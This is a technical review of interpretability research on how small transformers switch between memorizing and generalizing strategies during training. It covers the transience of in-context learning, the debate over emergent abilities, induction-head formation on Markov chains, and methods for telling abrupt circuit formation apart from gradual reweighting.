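$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right).$$

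| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of training steps so far |
| $\Delta L$ | How much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on sequences from the training tasks |
| $\alpha$ | How quickly the benefit of further training diminishes |
| $\gamma$ | A constant that sets the overall rate of learning |
| $K_M$, $K_G$ | Complexity of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, in bits |
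| $\beta$ | How strongly training favors simple solutions |

The formula adapts Bayes' rule, which says how to update the odds between two hypotheses as evidence arrives. An ideal learner would start out preferring the simpler predictor, and each example would add an average of $\Delta L$ of evidence for the memorizing one, for a total of $N\,\Delta L$ after $N$ examples. Networks use examples less efficiently. Their loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training, so later examples contribute less, and the formula therefore replaces $N$ with a smaller quantity proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$.

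The second term is the initial preference for simplicity. A predictor's true complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it, which cannot be computed in general. The researchers estimate it by compressing the predictor's code together with any data it needs. The memorizing predictor needs the mix of every training urn, so its complexity grows with task diversity.

In an invented example where $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 0.02 and the whole complexity term is 10, the loss term is $0.02\sqrt{N}$.

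| Training steps | Loss term | Log-odds | Memorizing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 160,000 | 8 | −2 | 12% |
| 250,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 360,000 | 12 | 2 | 88% |
| 640,000 | 16 | 6 | 99.8% |

The log-odds grow smoothly at a slowing rate, but most of the change in behavior happens between 160,000 and 360,000 steps. Someone with checkpoints at only 40,000 and 640,000 steps would see the model using almost entirely one strategy and then almost entirely another.

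Whether this counts as discrete replacement depends on the length of the training run. Both shares exceed 10% for about 220,000 steps, which is a third of a 640,000-step run. The sample rule for discrete replacement allows at most a twentieth, so the same changeover would satisfy it in a run of 5 million steps. The changeover's length is also 88% of the 250,000 steps before its midpoint. If the complexity term were 100 instead of 10, the midpoint would come at 25 million steps, and the changeover would last about 9% of that time. The same smooth formula can therefore produce a long overlap or a nearly abrupt switch, relative to the time before it.

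### Testing the formula on three tasks

The researchers also tested the formula on regression and classification. In the regression task, each sequence pairs inputs with outputs from a hidden linear rule plus noise. The memorizing predictor averages the rules used in training, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. The generalizing predictor fits a new rule to the pairs by ridge regression, which favors small coefficients.

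In the classification task, each sequence contains items with one of two labels, followed by a noisy copy of one of the items. The network must give the copy's label. The memorizing predictor compares the copy with every item used in training and ignores the earlier items in the sequence. The generalizing predictor compares the copy with those earlier items and uses their labels. Here the two predictors do correspond to in-weights and in-context learning.

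Across the three tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings, such as sequence length and the width of the network's MLP. For each, they trained 11 networks with different task diversities. They then fitted just three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the predictions of all 11, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and keeping the rest for testing. The formula predicted the networks' outputs well, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task.

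The small number of parameters makes this more impressive. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, had used a mixture of four strategies to describe transformers trained on Markov chains, but they fitted the weights separately at every checkpoint. Wurgaft and colleagues count that this approach would often need over 900 parameters for one of their combinations of settings. Separate fitting does have an advantage for studying the shape of a change, because freely fitted weights can jump. The log-odds formula can produce only a smooth curve, so a sudden jump would appear as an error in the fit.

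As a check, Park and colleagues fitted the weights on sequences from chains used in training, then used those weights to predict the network's performance on new chains. The predictions captured both the rise and the later decline in that performance, which suggests that the weights were not accidents of the sequences used for fitting.

Some of Wurgaft and colleagues' other results are weaker evidence than they appear. The shares from their formula correlate at 0.98 to 0.99 with relative distance, which they did not use in fitting. But relative distance depends only on the network's outputs and the two predictors, so a formula that reproduces the outputs will nearly always reproduce relative distance too. Their measure of complexity also failed in three of the classification settings, where the networks memorized small sets of items more readily than the formula predicted, and the researchers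 had to multiply the size of the generalizing predictor's code by 5 to get a good fit.

The formula also leaves out the start of training. At step 0 the loss term is zero, so with a large complexity term the formula would describe an untrained network as an almost perfect generalizer. The researchers therefore included checkpoints only once some mixture of the two predictors described the network reasonably well. As a result, the fitted curves show the generalizing strategy's decline but miss most of its rise. Plotting the whole wave would require at least one more predictor, such as one that ignores the prompt and always gives the average answer.

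The formula implies that the memorizing share will eventually reach 100% whenever memorizing has the lower loss. But with a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the share in some networks leveled off well below 100%, which looks more like lasting coexistence. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought the curves closer to the formula, but not reliably. In the regression task, it worked when the learning rate rose to its peak over the first 500 steps, but not when the rise took 5,000.

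### How long generalization lasts

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the step at which the two predictors have equal shares:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the invented example, $N^*$ is $(10/0.02)^2$, or 250,000 steps. If doubling the number of urns doubles the complexity term and halves the loss difference, $N^*$ becomes $(20/0.01)^2$, or 4 million steps, which is 16 times as long. More urns make the memorizing predictor more complex. They also shrink its advantage in loss, because a long list of random urns resembles the distribution they came from. As that advantage approaches zero, $N^*$ approaches infinity, and generalization could last however long training continues.

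Wurgaft and colleagues tested this prediction in the urn task with a falling learning rate. They trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, on 256 urns for 2 million steps, and on 512 urns for 10 million. As predicted, the time to transience grew faster than linearly with task diversity. In the two longest runs, however, the networks moved toward memorization more slowly than the formula implied.

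The result implies that a strategy with no transience in checkpoints up to step 100,000 could still fade after a million steps. If relative distance is still rising at the last checkpoint, the generalizing share has not leveled off, even if it is still close to 100%.

### A mixture of predictions and a mixture of circuits

The mixture model can fit a network's outputs well even if the network doesn't contain a separate circuit for each predictor and average their results. Suppose a network gives red a 40% chance after 50 red and 50 blue balls. It might be averaging 30% from a memorizing circuit and 50% from a generalizing circuit. But a single circuit could also produce 40% by taking the observed frequency of red and moving it partway toward the frequency in the nearest training urn.

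The mixture equation also doesn't quite match what we would expect if two circuits simply added their outputs, because it averages probabilities, while the parts of a transformer add to logits. If one predictor gives red a 1% chance and the other gives it 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%, but averaging the logits gives only about 9%. Testing prompts on which the predictors strongly disagree could distinguish the two kinds of averaging.

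The fitted share is also the same for every prompt. A network that used one predictor on half the prompts and the other on the rest could have the same relative distance overall as one that always mixed them equally. Individual prompts can also help show whether the share varies. A sequence of 50 red and 50 blue balls is about 1,500 times as likely to come from a new random urn as from one of the two training urns in the example. A network that took this into account, starting from even odds between a familiar urn and a new one, would give red a chance of almost exactly 50%, while a fixed equal mixture would give 40%.

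*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the circuits inside two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. Memorizing and generalizing mostly relied on different circuits. The most accurate generalizing strategy used an induction head. The most accurate memorizing strategy averaged information from the whole prompt into a summary of which chain had produced it, and a later MLP layer turned this summary into a prediction. When the researchers patched the summary from one chain's sequence into another's, the network predicted as if the first chain had produced the sequence.

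But Gibson and colleagues also found that the circuit built around a summary can generalize. They forced the second attention layer to attend equally to every position, which rules out an induction head. With enough room for the summary, the networks still memorized when trained on few chains and generalized when trained on many. Two predictors can therefore describe a network's behavior even when both kinds of prediction come from the same type of circuit.

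The urn networks are further evidence of this, because they have only one layer and never develop an induction head, yet show the same transience as networks that do. Separate strategies may also share parts. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in-context learning shares parts of its circuit with the strategy that eventually replaces it.

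### When different assumptions give the same prediction

Comparing next-token predictions can miss a difference between strategies, even when the aim is only to describe behavior. For example, one network might be trained only on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another on two urns, one all red and one all blue. Before any draws, both should give red a 50% chance, although they have learned different things about urns.

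*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a method that can distinguish them. The researchers have the network generate many long sequences from its own predictions, adding each generated ball to the prompt for the next, and record the frequency of each color in each sequence. In the example, sequences from the first network would all be about half red, while those from the second would be either all red or all blue. The spread of frequencies shows which urns are possible under the network's predictions, and the researchers can compare it with the spread that each predictor implies.

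With this method, Aswadi and colleagues reproduced the effect of task diversity and the transience of generalization in urn, regression and Markov-chain tasks. For urns with 12 colors and prompts of 16 balls, the generated sequences showed the shift from memorizing to generalizing as task diversity increased, but a comparison of predictions did not. This is good evidence that the shift is more than an artifact of how researchers compare predictions.

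Their regression results also show a limit of using only two predictors. When they gave a network trained on eight tasks a prompt from a new task, the rules implied by its generated sequences matched neither predictor. They could not tell whether the network was doing something else or violating the method's assumption that the order of the examples does not matter in the long run. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from training tasks, so their close fits do not show what networks do with new tasks.

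### Choosing between regions of weight space

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, also explain transience as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They start from a Bayesian theory about a network's weights. One region of possible weights contains networks that behave like the generalizing predictor, and another contains networks that behave like the memorizing one. In the notation used here, the log-odds in favor of the memorizing region after $n$ training examples are approximately

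$$n\,(L_G - L_M) - (\lambda_M - \lambda_G)\ln n.$$

$L_G$ and $L_M$ are the losses of the two solutions, and $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. The coefficient is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, so it works like a count of the parameters that affect the loss.

If the loss difference is 0.001 and the complexity difference is 20, the simpler solution has the advantage until about 248,000 examples and the more accurate one after that. In this formula, the complexity penalty grows more slowly than the loss term, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula the penalty is fixed and the loss term grows less than linearly.

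The odds in the two formulas also apply to different things. Wurgaft and colleagues use them to set the shares of two predictors averaged within one network. Carroll and colleagues use them to say which region of weight space is favored, and a network can be in only one region at a time. Taken literally, their theory is closer to discrete replacement. But in their experiments, networks trained on 182 or 256 regression tasks ended up between the two predictors, although their loss was still falling slightly when training stopped.

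Carroll and colleagues tested their explanation by estimating the complexity of trained networks from how much the loss rose when they varied the weights slightly. As the number of tasks increased, the complexity of the memorizing networks rose and passed that of the generalizing ones at about the task diversity where transience began, which fits the theory. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate stopped rising, which the theory did not predict. The researchers suspect that these networks memorized their tasks only approximately. The method also cannot measure the complexity of a memorizing solution that no network reached. Wurgaft and colleagues can compress any predictor they can write down, but the compressed size does not show how hard that predictor is for a transformer to implement.

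Neither account fully explains why some networks continue to generalize. In Carroll and colleagues' theory, networks should always switch to the memorizing solution eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks did not switch within 150,000 steps. The superlinear growth of $N^*$ suggests that they needed more time. But the network trained on 362 tasks performed best on new tasks at step 28,300 and still had not switched more than 120,000 steps later. It may have lacked the capacity to memorize so many tasks accurately, or it may have become harder to change as training went on. Carroll and colleagues considered all these explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

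## Telling abrupt circuit formation from gradual reweighting

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula describes a smooth shift in the shares of two strategies, while Carroll and colleagues' theory, taken literally, describes a jump from one region of weight space to another. The same checkpoints can seem to support either account, depending on how a researcher scores, averages and plots them. The speed of a change in behavior alone does not distinguish circuit formation from reweighting, because a new mechanism can form slowly and a network can shift quickly between mechanisms it already has.

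### Scores that sharpen or flatten a change

Suppose a network's accuracy $p$ on each digit of a sum rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. If errors in different digits are independent, the network gets all $L$ digits right with probability $p^L$.

| Accuracy per digit | Wrong digits per five-digit answer | Five-digit answers fully right | Twenty-digit answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
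| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |

The first two columns change at a constant rate, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test can make the change look even more abrupt, because a network with low accuracy will often score exactly zero. With a true accuracy of 3%, for example, it has a 54% chance of getting none of 20 questions right.

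Scoring only the top-ranked answer can produce an even sharper jump. If the model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.48 to 0.52 on every two-choice question, accuracy goes from 0% to 100%.

Scoring by digit can also hide a real jump. For example, a network might always get four of an answer's five digits right but get the other wrong on half the questions because it never carries. If it learns to carry in a single step, the share of fully correct answers jumps from 50% to 100%, but accuracy per digit rises only from 90% to 100%, which a researcher could easily miss in a noisy curve. It is therefore safest to plot both scores, along with the logit difference between the answers that the two strategies predict.

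### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about these effects mainly in connection with model size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and which appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the choice of score. They tested the GPT-3 family on adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump in the largest models. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to give the right answer. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

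They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, one that requires the whole answer to match and one that counts only the top choice. This is good evidence that the choice of score produced many of the reported jumps, but weaker evidence that the underlying change was smooth, because the GPT-3 family had only four sizes. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a jump in that gap would look like a steady slope on a plot of four points.

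Some replies dispute the alternative scores. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a task of unscrambling words, on which token edit distance improved with scale at first and then leveled off. It was poorly correlated with fully correct answers, so its smoothness reveals little about when models learn the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps remain under other scores. It also objects to the number that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps,

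$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

where $y_i$ is the performance of the $i$-th model in order of size and the sign is positive if performance rises. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give only 8.5, which falls below the threshold despite the leap at the end. If the first three scores were 5%, 5.5% and 6%, the result would be 170. The number therefore depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the leap.

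Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most relevant reply here, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, because they used training checkpoints. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and plotted performance on twelve tests against each checkpoint's pretraining loss. Performance improved from the start on eight tests. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two sets of exam questions, the probability the models gave to the right answer also began to rise near that point, so scoring only the models' top choices did not create the threshold.

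The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, began to improve before the threshold. But it can improve while the model is still only guessing. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, which is better.

Du and colleagues found that performance began to improve late, after the threshold, and then climbed gradually rather than jumping. Their checkpoints were also about 43 billion tokens apart. Because loss falls more and more slowly as training continues, a steep rise on a plot of performance against loss can take a long time.

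*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the score, subset of questions or prompt is changed, and whether the mechanism changes at the same time. All four checks also apply to a series of checkpoints. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. The change is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one score, but such measures cannot show which mechanism changed.

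### Averages over questions and over runs

Averaging usually has the opposite effect and makes abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose a network learns 100 questions, each in a single step, with the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000, and so on. Its average accuracy rises in an almost straight line for 100,000 steps. A second network has almost the same average if its probability of a right answer rises steadily from 0 to 1 on all the questions together over the same period. The individual questions show the difference, because halfway through training the first network's probability is either 0 or 1 on each question, while the second's is 0.5 on all of them.

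Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes that don't show up in averages. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers, recorded the loss on each digit of each answer every 20 steps, and grouped digits whose losses fell at similar times. The groups largely matched the digits' positions (thousands, hundreds, tens and units), but none isolated carrying, since at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry.

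A digit may depend on several skills learned at different times, so the researchers also split each change in loss by direction in weight space. If the weights move by $\Delta\theta$ between two checkpoints, the change in loss on example $x$ is roughly

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle,$$

where each $b$ is one direction. The first factor is how steeply the loss on that example changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. The researchers also added a correction for curvature. When they grouped examples by their loss along single directions, carries made up as much as 97% of a group.

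In about 36% of these groups, they found a "breakthrough" after step 1,000, by which time the overall loss was flat. To find where a breakthrough starts in a curve $f$, they look for the step $t$ that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)],$$

the difference between the change just after $t$ and the change just before it. Every curve that isn't perfectly straight has a step where this is largest, including a gentle slope with some noise. The 36% therefore shows when the groups changed most noticeably, but not how abruptly. For that, one also needs the duration of the change, such as the number of steps between 10% and 90% of the total rise.

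Averaging over training runs that switch at different steps hides abrupt changes, much as averaging over strategies misled researchers about children's addition. Plotting the runs separately, or aligning them at their switching points before averaging, avoids this problem.

A summary of many runs can also jump when the underlying change is gradual. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to handle longer numbers. As the models grew, the most common outcome jumped from failure to success, but the fraction of successful runs mostly rose gradually. If that fraction goes from 40% to 60%, the most common outcome flips, and a researcher who trains one model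 of each size might also see a jump.

The clusters remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on the worst token's loss. They also appeared in a language model with half a billion weights. The researchers made 80 copies of the model, reset the last attention layer of each with different random values, and continued training on text that included 10% exam questions. Some copies scored near 0% on the exam because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With over 20% exam questions, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. This is strong evidence that some differences between runs are all-or-nothing. But the experiment compares runs at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether each successful run improved abruptly.

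### Sparse checkpoints and logarithmic axes

If a change takes 2,000 steps and the checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, there is an 80% chance that no checkpoint falls within it. The plot will then show one strategy at one checkpoint and another at the next, however smooth the change was. A researcher can conclude only that the change took less than 10,000 steps. Wide spacing can also make separate changes look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a BERT language model whose use of contexts of every length seemed to improve at the same time, and notes that sparser checkpoints late in training may explain this. When the original training code and data are available, the best solution is to rerun the interval and save more checkpoints, as Chan and colleagues did for the first 1,000 steps of OLMo-2.

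Many papers plot training on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten gets the same width. On an axis from step 1 to step 1,000,000, a change between steps 100 and 1,000 fills 17% of the width, although it takes less than 0.1% of the run. A change between steps 500,000 and 1,000,000 takes half the run but fills only 5% of the width, so it looks abrupt. Researchers often space their checkpoints logarithmically too. With ten checkpoints for every factor of ten, the gap after step 500,000 is about 130,000 steps. Readers can judge abruptness better if they work out how many steps the change took, both as a fraction of the run and relative to the number of steps before it.

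### How researchers came to see induction heads as abrupt

The formation of induction heads is the most studied abrupt change in transformers. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021, and in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked its formation to a sudden drop in language models' loss. Researchers later studied what determines when the drop occurs. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), researchers in 2024 isolated interacting parts of the circuit that drive its formation, and in 2026 Aoyama and colleagues related the timing to the amount of training data, how often it repeats itself and how reliably the same continuation follows.

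Much of this research uses synthetic data, because ordinary text contains too many patterns to calculate what each strategy would predict. The data often comes from a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) lists several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which transformers trained on such data developed mechanisms resembling induction heads. Gibson and colleagues used Markov chains to study both an abrupt change and a gradual one in the same small transformer.

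### Four strategies for predicting a Markov chain

Each training run uses a fixed set of $K$ chains, each with ten states. Every training sequence contains up to 256 states generated by one randomly chosen chain, and the network must predict them one by one. The network has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP.

The model has four possible strategies, because it can either memorize the training chains or generalize from the sequence alone, and it can use either single states or pairs of neighboring states. Suppose there are only two states and the sequence so far is ABABABABA. Two of the training chains have A and B equally often, but one switches states 90% of the time and the other only 10% of the time.

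| Strategy | Method | Chance of B next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Count how often each state has appeared | 45% |
| 2-Gen | Count what has followed the current state | 83% |
| 1-Mem | Identify the chain from how common each state is | 50% |
| 2-Mem | Identify the chain from pairs of states | 90% |

Both generalizing strategies add one imaginary observation per state. 1-Gen gives $(4+1)/(9+2)$ because four of the nine states are B, and 2-Gen gives $(4+1)/(4+2)$ because B has followed A all four times. 1-Mem weights the two chains equally, because both have equal numbers of A and B, so it averages 90% and 10%. 2-Mem puts almost all its weight on one chain because the sequence has eight switches in a row.

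Gibson and colleagues compared each network's predictions with all four strategies at checkpoints throughout training. At first, nearly all the networks were closest to 1-Gen. With few chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually toward 2-Mem. With more than about 94 chains, they changed abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. Some of these later drifted toward 2-Mem.

The researchers also measured the attention heads directly. They measured how much of its attention the first layer gives to the immediately preceding state, and how much the second layer gives to states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current state, as an induction head does. They also calculated the effective number of positions a layer attends to, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of its attention. For example, this number is 256 for a head that divides its attention evenly among 256 positions.

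| Strategy | First layer's attention to the preceding state | Second layer's induction attention | Positions the second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen or 1-Mem | Low | Low | Not decisive |
| 2-Mem | High | Low | Many |
| 2-Gen | High | High | Few |

These measures cannot separate 1-Gen from 1-Mem, because the first layer averages over the whole sequence in both. Telling those two apart requires the network's predictions or a full tracing of the circuit. The measures do separate 2-Gen from 2-Mem, even on long sequences from training chains, where both predict almost the same thing.

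### Why slow growth ends in a sudden drop

To explain the abrupt change, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to a model with a handful of parameters. Two of them do most of the work. The parameter $\delta$ sets how strongly the first layer prefers the preceding state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second layer prefers positions whose preceding state matches the current one. Both start at zero. At the 256th position, the share of the first layer's attention that goes to the preceding state is

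$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{255 + e^{\delta}}.$$

The second layer can match states only to the extent that the first layer has marked them, so its preference depends on $\beta$ times roughly this share. Suppose, for example, that $\beta$ and $\delta$ grow at the same constant rate, a tenth of the positions match, and every position behaves like the 256th.

| $\beta$ and $\delta$ | First layer's attention to the preceding state | Second layer's attention to matching positions |
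|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 2 | 3% | 10% |
| 4 | 18% | 18% |
| 6 | 61% | 81% |
| 8 | 92% | 99% |

The first half of the growth has little visible effect, and then the induction head starts working almost at once. The actual change comes earlier than in the table, because positions near the start of a sequence have fewer competitors. The researchers place the sudden drop in the loss where both parameters are around 1. The drop is also sharper, because the parameters start growing faster when they reach that point.

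It is less obvious why they start growing in the right direction. Each seems useless without the other, so one might expect the loss to depend only on their product, which is the same whether both are positive or both are negative. Gibson and colleagues found two weak biases in the data that favor positive values. For instance, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the preceding state helps a little even without an induction head. Near the start, the parameters therefore follow approximately

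$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = r, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} = s + r\beta,$$

with small constants $r$ and $s$, where $s$ comes from the tendency to return. At first $\beta = rt$ and $\delta \approx st$, so both grow in a straight line. If $s$ is zero, $\delta$ has to wait for $\beta$ and grows as $r^2t^2/2$. The researchers tested this by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the tendency to return, and $\delta$ then grew with the square of time, as predicted.

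The theory predicts how the duration of the plateau before the drop grows with sequence length. This prediction held for simpler position encodings and basic gradient descent, but failed with the rotary position encoding that the original network uses. The explanation for the sudden drop is therefore better supported than the prediction of its timing.

In this model, the path that becomes the induction head already has a third of the weight in the output during the plateau, but it makes the same predictions as 1-Gen at that stage. Someone who measured only the path's weight might think the induction strategy had a 33% share from the beginning. A contribution counts toward a strategy's share only if it pushes the output toward that strategy's answers.

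### The gradual changes

The network's predictions appear to change gradually from 1-Mem to 2-Mem, but the change involves more than reweighting. 2-Mem needs the first layer to attend to the preceding state. This attention is absent under 1-Mem and rises sharply as the network enters the region where it uses pairs. The second layer then builds a summary, and the estimated information this summary carries about which chain produced the sequence grew during training toward the maximum of $\log_2 K$ bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. This is closest to the pattern in which part of a mechanism forms quickly but its influence grows slowly.

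The speed of this change is also hard to judge from the predictions. When there are few chains and the sequence is long, either single states or pairs are enough to identify the right chain, so 1-Mem and 2-Mem give nearly the same answers. Their answers would differ more on short sequences and on chains with similar numbers of each state.

Averaging may hide abrupt steps in the later drift from 2-Gen to 2-Mem. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized once the network's loss on its sequences was at least 0.001 below the 2-Gen strategy's loss. The fraction of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve, which could have happened because the network memorized each chain suddenly, at different times, or because it improved slowly on all of them until one after another passed the threshold. Plotting each chain's loss over training would distinguish the two.

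The researchers spaced their checkpoints logarithmically over a million steps, but a logarithmic axis cannot explain the contrast between the abrupt and gradual changes. It stretches out the first 10,000 steps, when the induction head typically forms in networks that generalize, and compresses the later steps, when the drift toward 2-Mem occurs. The contrast would therefore be greater on a linear axis.

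### Two circuits and a gate

The number of chains determines which change happens, and the boundary is sharp. Gibson and colleagues explain it with a model in which two circuits, $a$ and $b$, compete for control of the output. Let $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ be the probabilities that they give to the state that really came next. A gate $\vartheta$ between 0 and 1 mixes them:

$$\pi = \vartheta\,\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\pi_b, \qquad L = -\ln \pi.$$

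Training moves the gate in the direction that lowers the loss, which is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \vartheta} = \frac{\pi_a - \pi_b}{\pi}.$$

This is positive whenever $a$ predicts better, so the gate shifts toward the better circuit. For a weight $u$ that belongs only to $a$ and a weight $v$ that belongs only to $b$, the same calculation gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\vartheta}{\pi}\,\frac{\partial \pi_a}{\partial u}, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{1-\vartheta}{\pi}\,\frac{\partial \pi_b}{\partial v}.$$

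Each circuit's training signal is therefore proportional to its weight in the mixture. If $\pi_a$ is 0.4 and $\pi_b$ is 0.2, then with the gate at 0.5 both signals are multiplied by 1.67. With the gate at 0.9, the multipliers are 2.37 for $a$ and 0.26 for $b$, so $b$ learns about a sixth as fast as before. If the gate moves faster than the circuits learn, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if $b$ would eventually have become the better predictor.

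In this account, 1-Mem and 2-Gen are in a race. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. The researchers counted a network as having an induction head if the second layer's induction attention exceeded 0.45 at some point in training, which put the boundary near 94 chains. They then trained 64 networks on 94 chains, each from a different random start. Some formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

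Two interventions tested the race between the induction head and memorization. The first cut the training signal for the first layer's attention to the preceding state tenfold, without changing what the network computes, and allowed more training time to compensate. This slowed the induction head, and the boundary rose about twofold. The second gave the last MLP the identity of the chain, which sped up memorization, and the boundary rose about tenfold. Further checks showed that each intervention mainly affected its intended circuit.

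The first result is the cleaner evidence. If the boundary depended only on how many chains the network can store, slowing the other circuit should not have moved it. Giving the network the identity of each chain speeds up memorization but also makes the task easier, so the tenfold shift may not come from faster memorization alone.

The gate model simplifies the network by assuming that the two circuits have separate weights, but the network has only one attention head per layer. 1-Mem needs the first head to spread its attention over the whole sequence, while 2-Gen needs it to focus on the preceding state. The strategies therefore also compete for the same head, and the network cannot keep both fully formed and change only the balance between them.

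### Deciding between formation and reweighting

By these measures, the change from 1-Gen to 2-Gen is abrupt formation, because the second layer's induction attention is close to its baseline before the change and rises as the loss drops. But calling the induction head "absent" before the change can only mean that it is too weak to affect the answers, since its parameters grow throughout the plateau in the simplified model.

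Not finding a strategy in the answers is weak evidence that it is absent unless the test is large. If a strategy determines 1% of answers, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The measurements in the table below apply to checkpoints before and during the change.

| Measurement | Result under formation | Result under reweighting | When it cannot decide |
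|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the later mechanism before the change | Logits do not move | Logits move toward the later strategy's answer, even if the top answer stays the same | The mechanism's function has moved between parts, and the researcher patched only its final location |
| Disable the earlier mechanism before the change | Answers fall to chance or to some third strategy | The later strategy's answers appear | The two mechanisms share parts, so disabling one damages both |
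| Track an internal measure specific to the later mechanism | It rises from its baseline during the change | It is already high and changes little | Another strategy also raises it, as 2-Mem does with attention to the preceding state |
| Track each mechanism's push toward its own answer | The later mechanism's push starts near zero | Both push from the start, and the ratio changes | Much of the effect passes through later parts of the network |
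| Score questions on which the strategies disagree | The later strategy's answers are missing at first | They appear at a low rate from the start | The strategies' predictions nearly agree, the test is small, or the first checkpoint comes too late |

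## Testing whether mechanisms compete, cooperate or replace one another

Knowing when a mechanism formed, and how abruptly, does not tell us how it affected the others. Suppose strategy A's curve falls while strategy B's rises. B may have displaced A, A may have helped B to form and then faded, or A may have faded for reasons unrelated to B. If the curves show shares that add up to 100%, one has to fall whenever the other rises, so A's falling share doesn't prove that A became weaker.

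Researchers have to intervene in training to find out whether two mechanisms, A and B, compete, cooperate or replace one another. The basic test is to prevent A from forming and then measure B on questions that the network can answer only by using B.

| What happens to B without A | How A affects B |
|---|---|
| B forms sooner or becomes stronger | A competes with B |
| B forms later or not at all | A helps B |
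| B's curve stays the same | A has little effect on B |

Researchers should also run the test the other way around, because B may affect A even if A does not affect B.

One way to intervene is to combine the first layer from one checkpoint with the second layer from another and test the hybrid without further training. If the hybrid works, the transplanted layer can function at both points in training. Failure is harder to interpret, because the two layers may represent the same information in different ways.

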